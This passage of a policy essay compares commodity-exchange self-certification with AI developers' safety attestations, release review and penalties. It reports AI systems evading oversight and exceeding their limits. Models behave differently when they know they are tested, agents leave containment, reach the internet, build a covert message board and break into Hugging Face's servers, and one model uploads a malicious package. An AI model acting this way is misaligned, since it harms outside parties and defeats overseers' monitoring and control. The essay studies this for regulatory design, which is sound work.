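Perplexity is easy to check in some ways. Anyone with the model and the text can repeat the calculation without deciding whether an answer was helpful or dangerous. But OpenAI used text from its own codebase, which it had kept out of training. By the standard of Appendix C, that source may be reliable but is not publicly available. A regulator could solve this by keeping its own secret text and testing every developer's models on it.

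The harder problem is that the number does not reflect all of a model's training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a reply published on 4 December by Anthropic's chief science officer, includes the company's own loss curve and calls loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. Developers measure loss after the first stage of training, so it does not reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to write code, solve scientific problems and behave as an assistant. Two models with the same perplexity could therefore differ greatly in what they can do. Kaplan also thought the measure was easy to game, and that a limit on it would push developers to do more reinforcement learning.

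As Kaplan describes Pachocki's plan, developers would set common limits using other measurements as well as loss, and would not cross a limit until they were good enough at understanding and monitoring their models. Within such a plan, a perplexity figure could support a factual claim about capability, but it would be weak support for a claim about safety because it doesn't measure whether the finished model refuses to help with a weapon. A rainfall contract avoids this problem because it pays on the reading itself, which doesn't have to stand in for anything else.

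### Mistakes about the test itself

A developer can also be wrong about the conditions of its own test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In one case, a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

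If Anthropic had attested before these discoveries that it ran the tests in isolation, the statement would have been false, though made in good faith. An official who read only the test report would have had no reason to doubt it. Someone would have had to inspect the network settings or the record of the models' connections to find the mistake.

The incidents also make the test results harder to interpret. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. A model that treats its situation as an exercise may do things it would not do otherwise, or it may behave better than it would unobserved.

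There is evidence that models can often tell when they are being tested. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to distinguish test material from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Schoen and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, altered how aware models were of being tested and found that the models took fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, when they were more aware.

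Those experiments used models from 2025, and the size of the effect may well differ in current models. The effect still weakens any inference from good behaviour in a test to good behaviour in use. The CFTC's methods don't help with this problem, because copper in a warehouse doesn't change when an inspector arrives.

The agency's advice on manipulation suggests a partial remedy, although applying advice about contracts to models is an inference. An attestation based on a single test that the developer designs and runs resembles a contract whose result depends on one person. Several tests by different teams, with some evidence drawn from ordinary use, would be harder for the developer or the model to distort.

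### Three sentences in one attestation

Suppose a developer wants to release version 3.1 of a model in February 2027. Its attestation might contain three sentences, each a different kind of claim.

- Facts: "We gave 80 novices a laboratory task; 18 of the 40 with access to version 3.1 completed it, and 12 of the 40 without access did."
- Conduct: "We followed our safety framework, which forbids release if access raises the success rate by 20 percentage points or more."
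- Conclusion: "The risk of releasing version 3.1 is acceptable."

The factual sentence is the easiest to check. An official or outside auditor could compare it with the participants' records, the transcripts and the identity of the model they used. It would be false if the numbers were wrong or if the developer had tested another version. It could be accurate but still mislead if the developer had run three such studies and reported only the most reassuring one. So the developer should also have to state that it has listed every relevant test it ran, including any it abandoned. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely reveals the precise conditions of a test or whether a company softened or withheld bad results.

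Checking the sentence about conduct requires more access. The official would need the framework as it stood on the day of the decision, internal records of who approved the release, and interviews with staff. The success rates were 45 and 30 percent, so the measured increase was 15 points, below the developer's limit.

But with so few participants, the 95 percent confidence interval for the increase runs from about −6 to +36 points. The developer followed the framework if its limit applies to the measured increase, but broke it if the limit applies to the largest plausible increase. If the framework doesn't specify which increase the limit applies to, the sentence would be hard to call false.

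A developer can reach a good conclusion through a poor process. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment*, a commentary on one Anthropic release, argued that the company had been right to release the model but that its process for deciding was "breaking down". Following procedures doesn't guarantee a good conclusion either. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found serious safety problems had persisted in Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, despite formal compliance with procedures.

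The third sentence is the hardest to check, because "acceptable" depends on how much risk the public should bear and for what benefit, which no set of records can settle. With enough access, experts can still examine whether the evidence supports the developer's reasoning. For example, METR received a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions for its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report. The risk report relied substantially on nonpublic evidence, including the company's own tests and its monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up research.

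Anthropic has since proposed wider access. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes its plan to have evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. Even that access might leave doubts. Brundage and colleagues set out four levels of assurance, and an auditor could rule out significant deception by the audited company only at the highest. They think the top two levels are not yet feasible.

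| Claim | Who could check it | Access needed | When it could fairly be called false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Officials or auditors with some technical skill | Raw results, test settings, a log of all tests, the model itself | The tests, conditions or results differed from the description |
| Conduct | Auditors or investigators | The framework in force at the time, decision records, staff | The developer broke a rule that was clear enough to break |
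| Conclusion | Specialists in the particular risk | All of the above, plus the developer's reasoning and contrary evidence | The developer did not believe it, or hid evidence against it |

The last column is an inference about what would be fair, and a statute could define falsity differently. Under this reading, a terrible accident would not by itself make the conclusion false, because the developer might have judged a small risk correctly and been unlucky.

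### Does the attestation cover version 3.2?

Developers update models often, so a regulator would have to decide when an old attestation stops applying. The CFTC lets an exchange certify a class of swaps together only if they all use the same pricing method as an earlier product. This works because the method determines what each swap will pay.

A developer could satisfy similar wording by running identical tests on every version, but the results can differ between versions. The developer could justify relying on old results only if the new version had the same weights, safeguards and tools. One attestation could then cover a lower price or a move to another data centre, but little that a developer would call a new version.

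Appendix C has a more practical approach to similar products. If a closely related commodity already has an active contract, the CFTC lets an exchange describe only the parts of the market that bear on the terms that differ. An AI developer might likewise file a short supplement listing what changed in version 3.2, with new results for the risks the change could affect.

The developer would have to be careful in judging which risks those are. Moving a wheat contract's delivery point doesn't change the required grade of wheat, but training a model further to help chemists may also make it more willing to answer dangerous questions about biology. A sensible rule would therefore require a small set of core tests on every version whose weights have changed, including tests that seem unrelated to the change.

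An attestation can also go out of date while the model stays the same, for instance when users discover a phrasing that gets past its filters. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend listing the assumptions behind each conclusion and having the conclusion lapse automatically when an important one fails. In the example, the developer could list the model's filters and available tools as assumptions. If it replaced the filters in March, the factual sentence about the novices would remain true, but the conclusion would lapse until it had tested the new ones.

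### Should the developer have to sign the conclusion?

Since facts and conduct are easier to check, a cautious legislator might require developers to attest only to those. The objection is that nobody would be answerable for the most important decision, which is whether to release the model. Version 3.1 could help someone cause a disaster even if every sentence in its attestation were true. The developer would say that it had reported its results and followed its framework, and officials would say that they had never approved the model.

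Kierans and colleagues give some support to this objection. They argue that secrecy about testing and decisions already makes it hard to verify safety claims or establish liability after harm occurs, and they want clear lines of accountability. They also show that a court can decide whether a precaution was reasonable without an agreed threshold in a statute. In a 1932 American case, the court held that a tugboat's owner had breached its duty of care because the boat had no working radio receiver, even though going without one was common. The court compared the cost of a receiver with the value of the lost cargo.

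Exchanges also certify conclusions. "Not readily susceptible to manipulation" is a judgement, and the estimate of deliverable copper is only evidence for it. If an exchange had to certify only the estimate, it could leave others to decide whether the supply was large enough. Because it must certify the conclusion, someone at the exchange has to consider all the evidence together before signing. Requiring a developer to sign a conclusion about safety might have the same effect.

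These are good reasons to require a conclusion, but "the risk is acceptable" is a poor choice. It is so vague that a careless developer could sign it safely, while a careful one might refuse because it recognizes how much is still unknown. The public might also take it as a guarantee.

A regulator could instead set the threshold itself and have the developer attest that the evidence shows the model is below it. If the rule used the same 20-point limit and required 95 percent confidence, the developer of version 3.1 could not truthfully sign, because its study is compatible with an increase of 36 points. If the success rates stayed at 45 and 30 percent, the developer would need about 700 novices in each group instead of 40 to bring the top of the confidence interval down to 20 points. It could run that larger study, add safeguards and test again, or tell the regulator that it does not know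 whether the model is below the limit.

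## Is it safe to release first and review later?

The developer of version 3.1 might need months to run its larger study, and someone has to decide whether customers can use the model in the meantime. Self-certification lets an exchange list a contract without a similar wait, which is tolerable largely because the exchange can undo most of the damage from a bad contract. Some AI releases are almost as easy to reverse, but others are permanent, and a model can do harm even before its developer releases it.

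### How an exchange undoes a bad contract

To end a contract early, an exchange stops new trading. It can then allow only trades that close existing positions, or close every position itself at a price it considers fair. If the CFTC finds an event contract contrary to the public interest, the exchange may no longer list it and the clearing house may no longer accept it.

Suppose traders hold 10,000 event contracts, all opened at $0.60. The "Yes" buyers have deposited $6,000 and the other side $4,000. If the exchange discovers that someone has rigged the outcome, it can return the deposits. The "Yes" buyers may protest if the price has since risen to $0.90, because their contracts would be worth $9,000. But the dispute is only about how to divide $10,000 that the clearing house already holds.

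The exchange also needs to know which traders to pay. On 23 November 2026 the CFTC adopted permanent reporting rules for fully collateralised event contracts, including a requirement to identify traders, according to *The CFTC Made Prediction Markets Permanent. Now Every Trader Gets a File* (Gayed, 2026).

Ordinary futures are harder to unwind, because margin covers only part of the possible loss. But they settle daily, so most of the money has already changed hands when trading stops.

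Some harm remains. A hotel owner who loses a hurricane contract in August may not find another before the storm, and a farmer who planted according to a manipulated price cannot replant. But these losses are mostly financial, and a court can order someone to repay them.

### Hosted models and published weights

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it within hours. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic disabled its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from them (Kahn, 2026). According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the company said the government had learned of a way, found by Amazon researchers, to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

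The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic said Fable 5 would be available worldwide the next day, DW reported. The withdrawal and the return were both quick, but withdrawing the model could not undo what users had already done with it. For example, anyone who had used it to find a weakness in a hospital's network would still know about that weakness.

Withdrawing a model also becomes more disruptive as more people depend on it. If a hospital uses one to schedule operations, switching it off may itself cause harm. A regulator that reviews a model six months after release may therefore find it harder to stop than on the first day, much as sports contracts became harder to remove once a million people had traded them.

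A developer that has published a model's weights can delete the download page, but existing copies keep working on other people's computers, and anyone with a copy can train away the safeguards. A review after release can only warn the public and help defenders prepare.

Developers have options between withholding a model and publishing its weights. DW reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. With a small group of known users, a developer can watch for misuse more closely and has fewer people to cut off.

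### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model available only inside the company. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws, and had reduced their safeguards for the test.

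The test contained 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents stuck on these tasks began to look for the answers elsewhere. They had already found unauthorised ways to leave messages for one another and reach the internet. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages.

Between 10 and 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face, ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Agents running another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, copied some private test data into a public dataset. OpenAI later quarantined the research model's weights, which stopped the model but could not retrieve any copies of the data that others had made.

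OpenAI missed several chances to prevent this. In late May, one of its teams noticed forbidden internet access and messages between agents. After the agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July, security staff closed a route they knew about, rebuilt the affected system and let testing resume. The leaders of that response did not know that the agents had built a message board or understand why communication between agents mattered. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July. By then Hugging Face had caught the attack and disclosed it without knowing who was responsible, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* recounts.

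A review window that opened at release would have come too late to help Hugging Face. The main model would never have triggered one, because it was "not intended for release", according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. California's confidential summaries on internal use are closer to what officials would need, but developers normally send them every three months. The agents' first message came on 12 May and the alert on 19 July, 68 days later, so the whole episode could have fallen between two summaries.

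One incident cannot show how often models cause harm during testing, but it suggests that a law should require some statements before release, for example when a developer is about to test a highly capable agent with reduced safeguards. The statement could cover how the developer has isolated the test, who monitors it and who can stop it. A regulator would still have to check the isolation, since OpenAI had also meant to keep its agents off the internet.

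### When is waiting worth the cost?

A simple test can compare the loss that a review might prevent with the benefits people give up while they wait. Holding a product back is worth it when

q × s × L > w × b

where q is the chance that the product is defective, s the chance that review finds the defect, L the loss that nobody can undo, w the number of days of waiting, and b the benefit lost per day. The left side is the average loss that review prevents. The right side is the cost of delay, which people bear whether or not the product is defective.

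The figures below are invented. The 45 days match the CFTC's basic period for approving a contract.

| | Futures contract | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a defect (q) | 1% | 1% |
| Chance that review finds it (s) | 50% | 50% |
| Loss that nobody can undo (L) | $2 million | $50 billion |
| Days of waiting (w) | 45 | 45 |
| Benefit lost per day (b) | $10,000 | $5 million |
| Average loss prevented (q × s × L) | $10,000 | $250 million |
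| Cost of delay (w × b) | $450,000 | $225 million |

On these figures, the exchange should list the contract at once, because even a perfect review would prevent an average loss of only $20,000. The developer should wait for the review before releasing the model, although the figures favor waiting only slightly.

The answer for the model depends heavily on s, the share of defects that review finds. The break-even point is 45 percent. If review finds 40 percent instead of 50, it prevents an average loss of $200 million, which is less than the delay costs. OpenAI's staff saw early signs of the problem and did not recognise them, which suggests that s can be low even for people with full access. Officials who received only a written summary would probably do worse, and a waiting period would then cost the public a lot for little protection.

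Outsiders can do better with proper access. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days on OpenAI's premises examining the incident for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). But they knew that something had gone wrong, which is a large advantage over someone reviewing a model that seems fine.

Reviewers should also find more with more time, so s rises with w, though probably by less each week. If every 45 days of review uncovers half the remaining defects, the best wait for this model would be about 28 days. Review would catch only 35 percent of defects, but the gain net of the cost of delay would be about $35 million, compared with $25 million for the full 45 days. A fixed waiting period can therefore be too long even when some waiting is sensible.

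L depends on how the developer releases the model. If the developer hosts it, L includes only the permanent harm that occurs before the model is withdrawn. If that harm is $5 billion, review before release prevents an average loss of $25 million, and the developer should release the model while the review continues. If the developer publishes the weights, L includes harm from every copy for years afterwards, and might well be the full $50 billion. The developer could host the model first and publish the weights only after review. Customers could use the hosted version in the meantime, so delaying the weights would cost much less than $5 million a day.

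The test is crude. It assumes that review never blocks a safe model and that finding a defect prevents all the harm. It also treats a certain loss of $225 million as equivalent to a small chance of a catastrophe with the same average loss. Many people would pay more than the average loss to avoid the catastrophe, as they do when they buy insurance.

### Who estimates the loss?

With the other figures unchanged, waiting is worthwhile if L exceeds $45 billion. A developer that puts L at $20 billion would release the model immediately, while a safety group that puts it at $200 billion would think waiting was obviously right, even if the two agreed about every test result.

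For a fully collateralised contract, anyone with the trading records can add up the deposits to find the most that traders could lose. The possible losses from an AI model can't be calculated this way, because few past disasters resemble the ones that safety laws are meant to prevent, and the losses depend on how many people misuse the model and how well others defend themselves.

A developer also has reason to give a low estimate of the loss, since delay costs it revenue. Officials may give a high one, because the public will blame them for a disaster they allowed but may never notice that a useful medicine arrived 45 days late. A regulator could reduce both biases by publishing its own estimate for each type of risk and inviting challenges before any particular model is under review.

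### Who can order a shutdown?

A regulator might accept a shorter wait if it could stop a dangerous model quickly. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in the U.S. House on 23 July, would give the Department of Homeland Security that power. Companies would have to stay able to shut down their models, cut off users or suspend particular accounts, and they would have to report incidents within 15 days.

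The department could order a shutdown, or something milder, only after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred. A model that hides its actions from a monitoring system or pursues a goal its developer did not intend would qualify, even if no one is hurt. So would unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million in damage. An alarming test result would not be enough, because the bill excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its faults.

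Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face break-in began during a red-teaming test and involved an unreleased model. The bill, introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the break-in, might therefore not have applied to the incident. Officials could argue that the agents left the test when they entered another company's servers, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. They would still have to show that the bill covers a model OpenAI hadn't offered to anyone outside the company.

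The bill might also fail to cover new models at first. It would cover a company only if the company earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. If "technology" means a particular model, one released in March 2027 would have earned nothing in 2026, so the department could not use the bill to shut it down during its first months on sale. The bill would let the department change the definition by rule, and the department should probably do so early.

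Once the department issued an order, the company would have to obey while it appealed. It would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and if the department did not answer within five days, the order would stand. Under most of the CFTC's procedures, by contrast, the exchange gets its way if the regulator does not respond. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. If it defied the order, it could be fined up to $20 million a day, which is less than the roughly $27 million a day taken in by a company earning $10 billion a year from a model. The department could also ask the Attorney General to seek a court order.

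Anthropic took the opposite approach in a draft bill it had been circulating in Congress, which Politico published in October 2026. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before blocking a model. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. No other agency could suspend a model.

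| Power | Status | What it requires | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFTC stay of a certified contract | In force | A false-certification case or a petition to change the contract's terms | The commissioners |
| Export controls, as used in June 2026 | In force | A national security concern | The Commerce Department |
| AI Kill Switch Act | In committee at the end of November 2026 | An incident outside testing | The Department of Homeland Security |
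| Anthropic's draft | Not introduced; Anthropic has promised revisions | A foreseeable and imminent catastrophic risk | A federal court |

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, explains that the court in Anthropic's draft would decide without deferring to officials or outside evaluators. It would have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. In terms of the waiting test, the court must weigh w × b. It considers L when it decides whether the risk passes the threshold, but the draft does not require it to treat a possible loss of $200 billion as more serious than one of $2 billion.

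Anthropic had reasons to want a judge involved. Quartz (2026) reported that on 10 June the company called for the government to have legal authority to block or delay dangerous deployments. Two days later, the Commerce Department's order led it to take its best models offline for everyone, though no court had examined the evidence. Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote the October draft to protect itself from a "capricious executive branch". In Senate talks, Anthropic also objected to giving the department a continuing power to seek injunctions, according to a Punchbowl report relayed in Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*.

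Court review protects against arbitrary orders, but it may take weeks. Congress could let officials stop a model immediately and have the order lapse after ten days unless a judge confirms it. At the hypothetical $5 million a day, a mistaken ten-day order would cost $50 million, which is small compared with the losses these powers are meant to prevent.

None of these emergency powers can replace a waiting period. The model in the example has a 1 percent chance of being defective, which is enough to justify a 45-day review. But no judge would call a 1 percent risk an imminent catastrophe, and the department would have no incident to point to. The review is supposed to produce the evidence that an emergency order requires.

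### Rivals abroad and defenders at home

Critics of waiting periods argue that foreign developers will not wait. An article on Rep. Ted Lieu's website describes American officials debating whether to restrict Chinese models with published weights, such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, as these models catch up with the leading American ones. If customers switch to such a model during a waiting period, the American developer loses sales and the public may end up with a product that has weaker safeguards.

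The waiting test can account for this objection. If competition doubles the cost of delay to $10 million a day, a 45-day wait costs $450 million and is no longer worthwhile. Competition can also reduce L. If a foreign model would enable half of the same harm anyway, holding back the American model can prevent only the other half, and the benefit of review falls to $125 million.

So the objection is strong when a rival already offers similar abilities, and weak when a model is well ahead of anything else available. Reviewers also know least about what a model can do when it is that far ahead. A developer that delays a release loses revenue and information from users, but it can keep working on its next model and need not lose its technical lead.

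Delaying a model's release can also hurt people who would use it for protection. A model that finds flaws in software can help a hospital repair its systems before criminals attack them. OpenAI expects other models, including open-source ones, to soon match the abilities of the models in the Hugging Face incident, so defenders may have little time.

If a developer releases a model to everyone at once, attackers get it on the same day as defenders. A waiting period could give defenders a head start if the developer let vetted hospitals, software companies and public agencies use the model during the review. These organizations would not have to wait for the model's benefits, and their reports might help reviewers find defects.

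American policy is already moving towards review before release. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to volunteer their models for tests of cyber abilities, with access up to 30 days before wider release. In the invented example, a 30-day wait would cost $150 million and be worthwhile if review found more than 30 percent of defects. But a developer in a hurry can decline a voluntary review, and an American waiting period could not stop a foreign company from publishing its weights abroad.

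## What keeps a company honest when it certifies its own product?

If a developer declines a voluntary review, the public has only the developer's word that its model is safe. Traders also rely on an exchange's word when a new contract opens. But the exchange is licensed, and it certifies the contract in a filing that rivals can read and that goes to officials it will have to deal with again.

### What stands behind an exchange's certificate

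In theory, an exchange risks its whole business each time it certifies a product. The U.S. Code's *Suspension or revocation of designation as registered entity* makes any breach of the Commodity Exchange Act or the CFTC's regulations grounds for suspending the exchange for up to 180 days or revoking its licence. An exchange that earns $1 million a day in fees would lose $180 million in a 180-day suspension, far more than it could gain by lying about one minor contract.

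The CFTC lists at least one exchange that lost its licence over misconduct. The Pacific Commodity Exchange in San Francisco, which traded coconut oil, palm oil and several metals, gave up its licence in a 1977 settlement after being charged with failing to enforce its own rules. Closing one of today's large exchanges would be much harder, because traders would need somewhere else to close their positions. These exchanges know that, so the threat of losing their licence is less believable.

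Fines are easier to use. eCFR's *Inflation-adjusted civil monetary penalties* lists a maximum of $1,136,100 for each violation by an exchange, or $1,487,712 for manipulation. The same limits apply to directors, officers and employees, so the CFTC can also fine the person who signed the certification. However, the U.S. Code's *Nonenforcement of rules of government or other violations* (2024) requires the agency to consider whether a fine would materially impair the exchange's ability to operate. An exchange that disobeys a final order to stop a violation commits a crime, and each further day is a separate offence.

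A fine of this size would not deter much by itself. If an exchange knowingly files one false certificate and the CFTC has a 10 percent chance of proving it, the expected fine is at most $113,610. A contract earning $10,000 a day in fees would cover that in 12 days. The fine could be larger if the CFTC found several violations, and the exchange would also have to pay its lawyers, but other pressures probably do more to keep exchanges honest.

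One check on an exchange's honesty is that its duties continue after trading opens. It must watch the market for manipulation, so its own surveillance staff may discover that the certification was wrong. CFTC staff periodically examine how well each exchange monitors its market. The exchange will also have later requests for the same officials, which probably helped CFTC staff obtain changes to the bitcoin futures in 2017.

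Rivals read the filings and have a commercial reason to object. A subsidiary of CME's parent company sued the CFTC for approving Kalshi's bitcoin perpetuals, which are futures without an expiry date. Law360's *CFTC Can't Withhold Records In Chicago Exchange's Perps Suit* reports that a federal judge ruled the agency had to give the court its records on the approval. That suit challenged an official decision. When an exchange certifies a contract and the CFTC does nothing, a rival may have no decision to challenge in court and be left only to complain.

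### Nine years of the Gemini case

The fullest enforcement record on a false statement about a certification concerns Cboe's bitcoin futures. In 2022 the CFTC sued Gemini, whose auction set the futures' settlement price, and it obtained a court order in January 2025. CFTC's *Gemini Trust Ordered to pay $5 Million* (2025) reports findings that Gemini told officials it was a "full reserve" exchange, where customers had to fund every transaction in advance. Gemini also misled them about self-trading, fee rebates and trading volume. The order found that Gemini reasonably should have known its statements were false or misleading, so the finding did not depend on a deliberate lie. Gemini paid $5 million and accepted a permanent injunction.

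In May 2026 the CFTC (2026) reversed its position and joined Gemini in asking the court to lift the injunction, saying the complaint should never have been filed. It said that the case had relied largely on a whistleblower known to lack credibility, that Gemini had been a victim of fraud, and that a commissioner had asked for the evidence before the vote and not received it in time. FindKnowDo's *CFTC and Gemini Jointly Move to Vacate $5 Million Consent Order* quotes the agency as conceding that its enforcement division had fallen "short of the standards expected of any litigant".

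*Federal Judge Rejects Gemini And CFTC Joint Bid To Vacate $5 Million* (Faridi, 2026) reports that Judge Alvin Hellerstein refused the request in October and that both the penalty and the injunction stand.

If the original case was sound, the penalty came seven years after the statements. If the new leadership is right, the agency punished a company on weak evidence. Either way, a firm deciding today how carefully to word a filing would learn little about the penalty for a false statement. That penalty may depend on who runs the agency when the case ends, although the judge's refusal shows that a court order is harder to abandon than an agency's policy.

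But exchanges also want to earn fees and to list products before their rivals do, a race that clearing members complained about in 2017. Under that pressure, even an honest exchange may do a thinner analysis than it would have done with another month.

### Which of these pressures do AI developers face?

No American developer needs a licence that depends on the safety of its models, and New York's registration, which begins in January 2027, will not change that. If a developer makes a false safety statement, officials can seek a fine or a court order, but the developer has no general operating licence for them to revoke.

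The fines in the new state laws are close to those for exchanges.

| Law | Maximum fine | Who can face it |
|---|---|---|
| Commodity Exchange Act, when the CFTC itself imposes the fine | $1,136,100 per violation, or $1,487,712 for manipulation | An exchange and its directors, officers and employees |
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Large frontier developers |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Large frontier developers |
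| California's Unfair Competition Law | $2,500 per violation | Any business |

$1 million is less than a day's revenue for a developer that takes in $500 million a year, the smallest to which most of SB 53 applies. California's ban on misleading statements does cover careless ones, which is close to the standard in the Gemini order.

Whistleblowers matter more for AI than for futures because so much of the evidence stays inside the company. SB 53 protects employees who report dangers and requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal channel, but it does not pay whistleblowers. The CFTC pays them 10 to 30 percent of what it collects in larger cases, which would be up to $1.5 million on a $5 million penalty. Protection from dismissal may not be enough for an AI researcher whose shares in the company are worth several million dollars. The CFTC's second thoughts about Gemini also show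 that officials have to check what whistleblowers tell them, which takes technical staff.

Investors can sue a company that misleads them about something important to the value of its shares. If a developer exaggerated how well it monitored its models and the share price fell when the truth came out, shareholders might recover their losses. A hospital attacked by one of those models would get nothing from that suit and would have to bring its own.

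Lawsuits by victims are a weaker check on larger disasters. Thomas (2026) argues in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that developers will discount the largest risks because they would be unable to pay for a catastrophe anyway. For example, a company worth $20 billion might have a model with a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $500 billion in damage. The expected harm would be $500 million, but the company could lose at most $20 billion, so its own expected loss would be $20 million. It would have no financial reason to spend $100 million on a safeguard that removed the risk, even though the public would gain five times the cost.

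Insurance fills only part of this gap. Thomas points out that all the private insurers of American nuclear plants together offer policies of only $500 million, less than the cover on a single commercial aircraft.

Some groups have gone to court before any such disaster. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reported in November that four advocacy organisations had asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and two other companies from developing or deploying new models. That is a very large request to make of a single judge, and the remedy is much less targeted than a fine for a particular false statement.

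### California's case against OpenAI

California's own suit is more conventional. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents. His office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state relies on the Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, an old doctrine against conduct that endangers the community. The deception claim under the Unfair Competition Law depends on the gap between what OpenAI promised about safety and what it did, so a company that had promised less would have less to fear from it. The nuisance claim concerns the danger itself, and a company could face it without having promised anything.

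The total penalty depends on how the court counts violations. If it treats one misleading web page as a single violation, the penalty is $2,500, far less than the $1 million in SB 53, but if the page misled 400,000 Californians and each counts separately, the penalty is $1 billion. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta also wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

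According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to give details of every incident it knew about. It allegedly answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. An exchange could try the same with CFTC staff, who have had trouble with late replies, but it would be withholding information from the agency that licenses it, whereas Bonta had to sue.

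OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and dealt constructively with Bonta's office. No court has yet ruled on the allegations. If OpenAI is right that its competitors share the problem, they are poor watchdogs, because they have little reason to draw attention to it.

Public embarrassment seems to have had some effect before the suit. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company asked the state in August to toughen a law it had opposed.

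Executives may have more to fear from a lawsuit that names them, because a company can treat a fine as a cost of business more easily than its chief executives can treat a judgment against them personally that way. In June 2026, Florida sued both OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, from the Florida Attorney General's Office, accuses them of suppressing internal safety warnings.

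### A standard the company can rewrite

All these penalties assume that the company has broken a rule. A developer that wrote the rule can change it instead.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the commitments in its safety framework to pause regardless of what other developers did. Thomas quotes the company's explanation that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Thomas thinks Anthropic had no choice, because a developer that spends longer on safety releases its models later, loses customers and may lose the investors who pay for its next model.

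A table with invented figures shows the difficulty. Each cell gives one developer's yearly profit, depending on whether it and an identical rival keep their promises to pause.

| | Rival keeps its promise | Rival drops its promise |
|---|---|---|
| Developer keeps its promise | $1 billion | $200 million |
| Developer drops its promise | $1.3 billion | $700 million |

Whatever the rival does, the developer earns more by dropping its promise. The same is true for the rival, so both drop their promises and earn $700 million each, when they could each have earned $1 billion and had safer models. A penalty of more than $500 million for dropping the promise would make keeping it the better choice whatever the rival did. With a penalty between $300 million and $500 million, each would keep its promise only if it expected the other to do the same. SB 53 sets no penalty for dropping a promise openly.

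The table also presents the developers somewhat too favorably. It assumes that each would gladly keep the promise if the other did, but a company may have its own reasons to want fewer constraints. Outsiders cannot easily tell which is the case, because a developer would give the same explanation either way. A commitment that a company withdraws when it becomes burdensome gave less assurance from the start than it appeared to.

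An exchange cannot loosen its own rules so freely, because it must file the change and wait. If Anthropic had had to follow the same procedure, its employees' objections might have reached officials before the change took effect. The procedure would have delayed the change by up to about three and a half months, but officials could not have blocked it permanently, because no American law obliged Anthropic to promise a pause.

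Letting developers revise their frameworks has some merit, because companies would be slow to make promises they could never withdraw.

### Auditors with deep access

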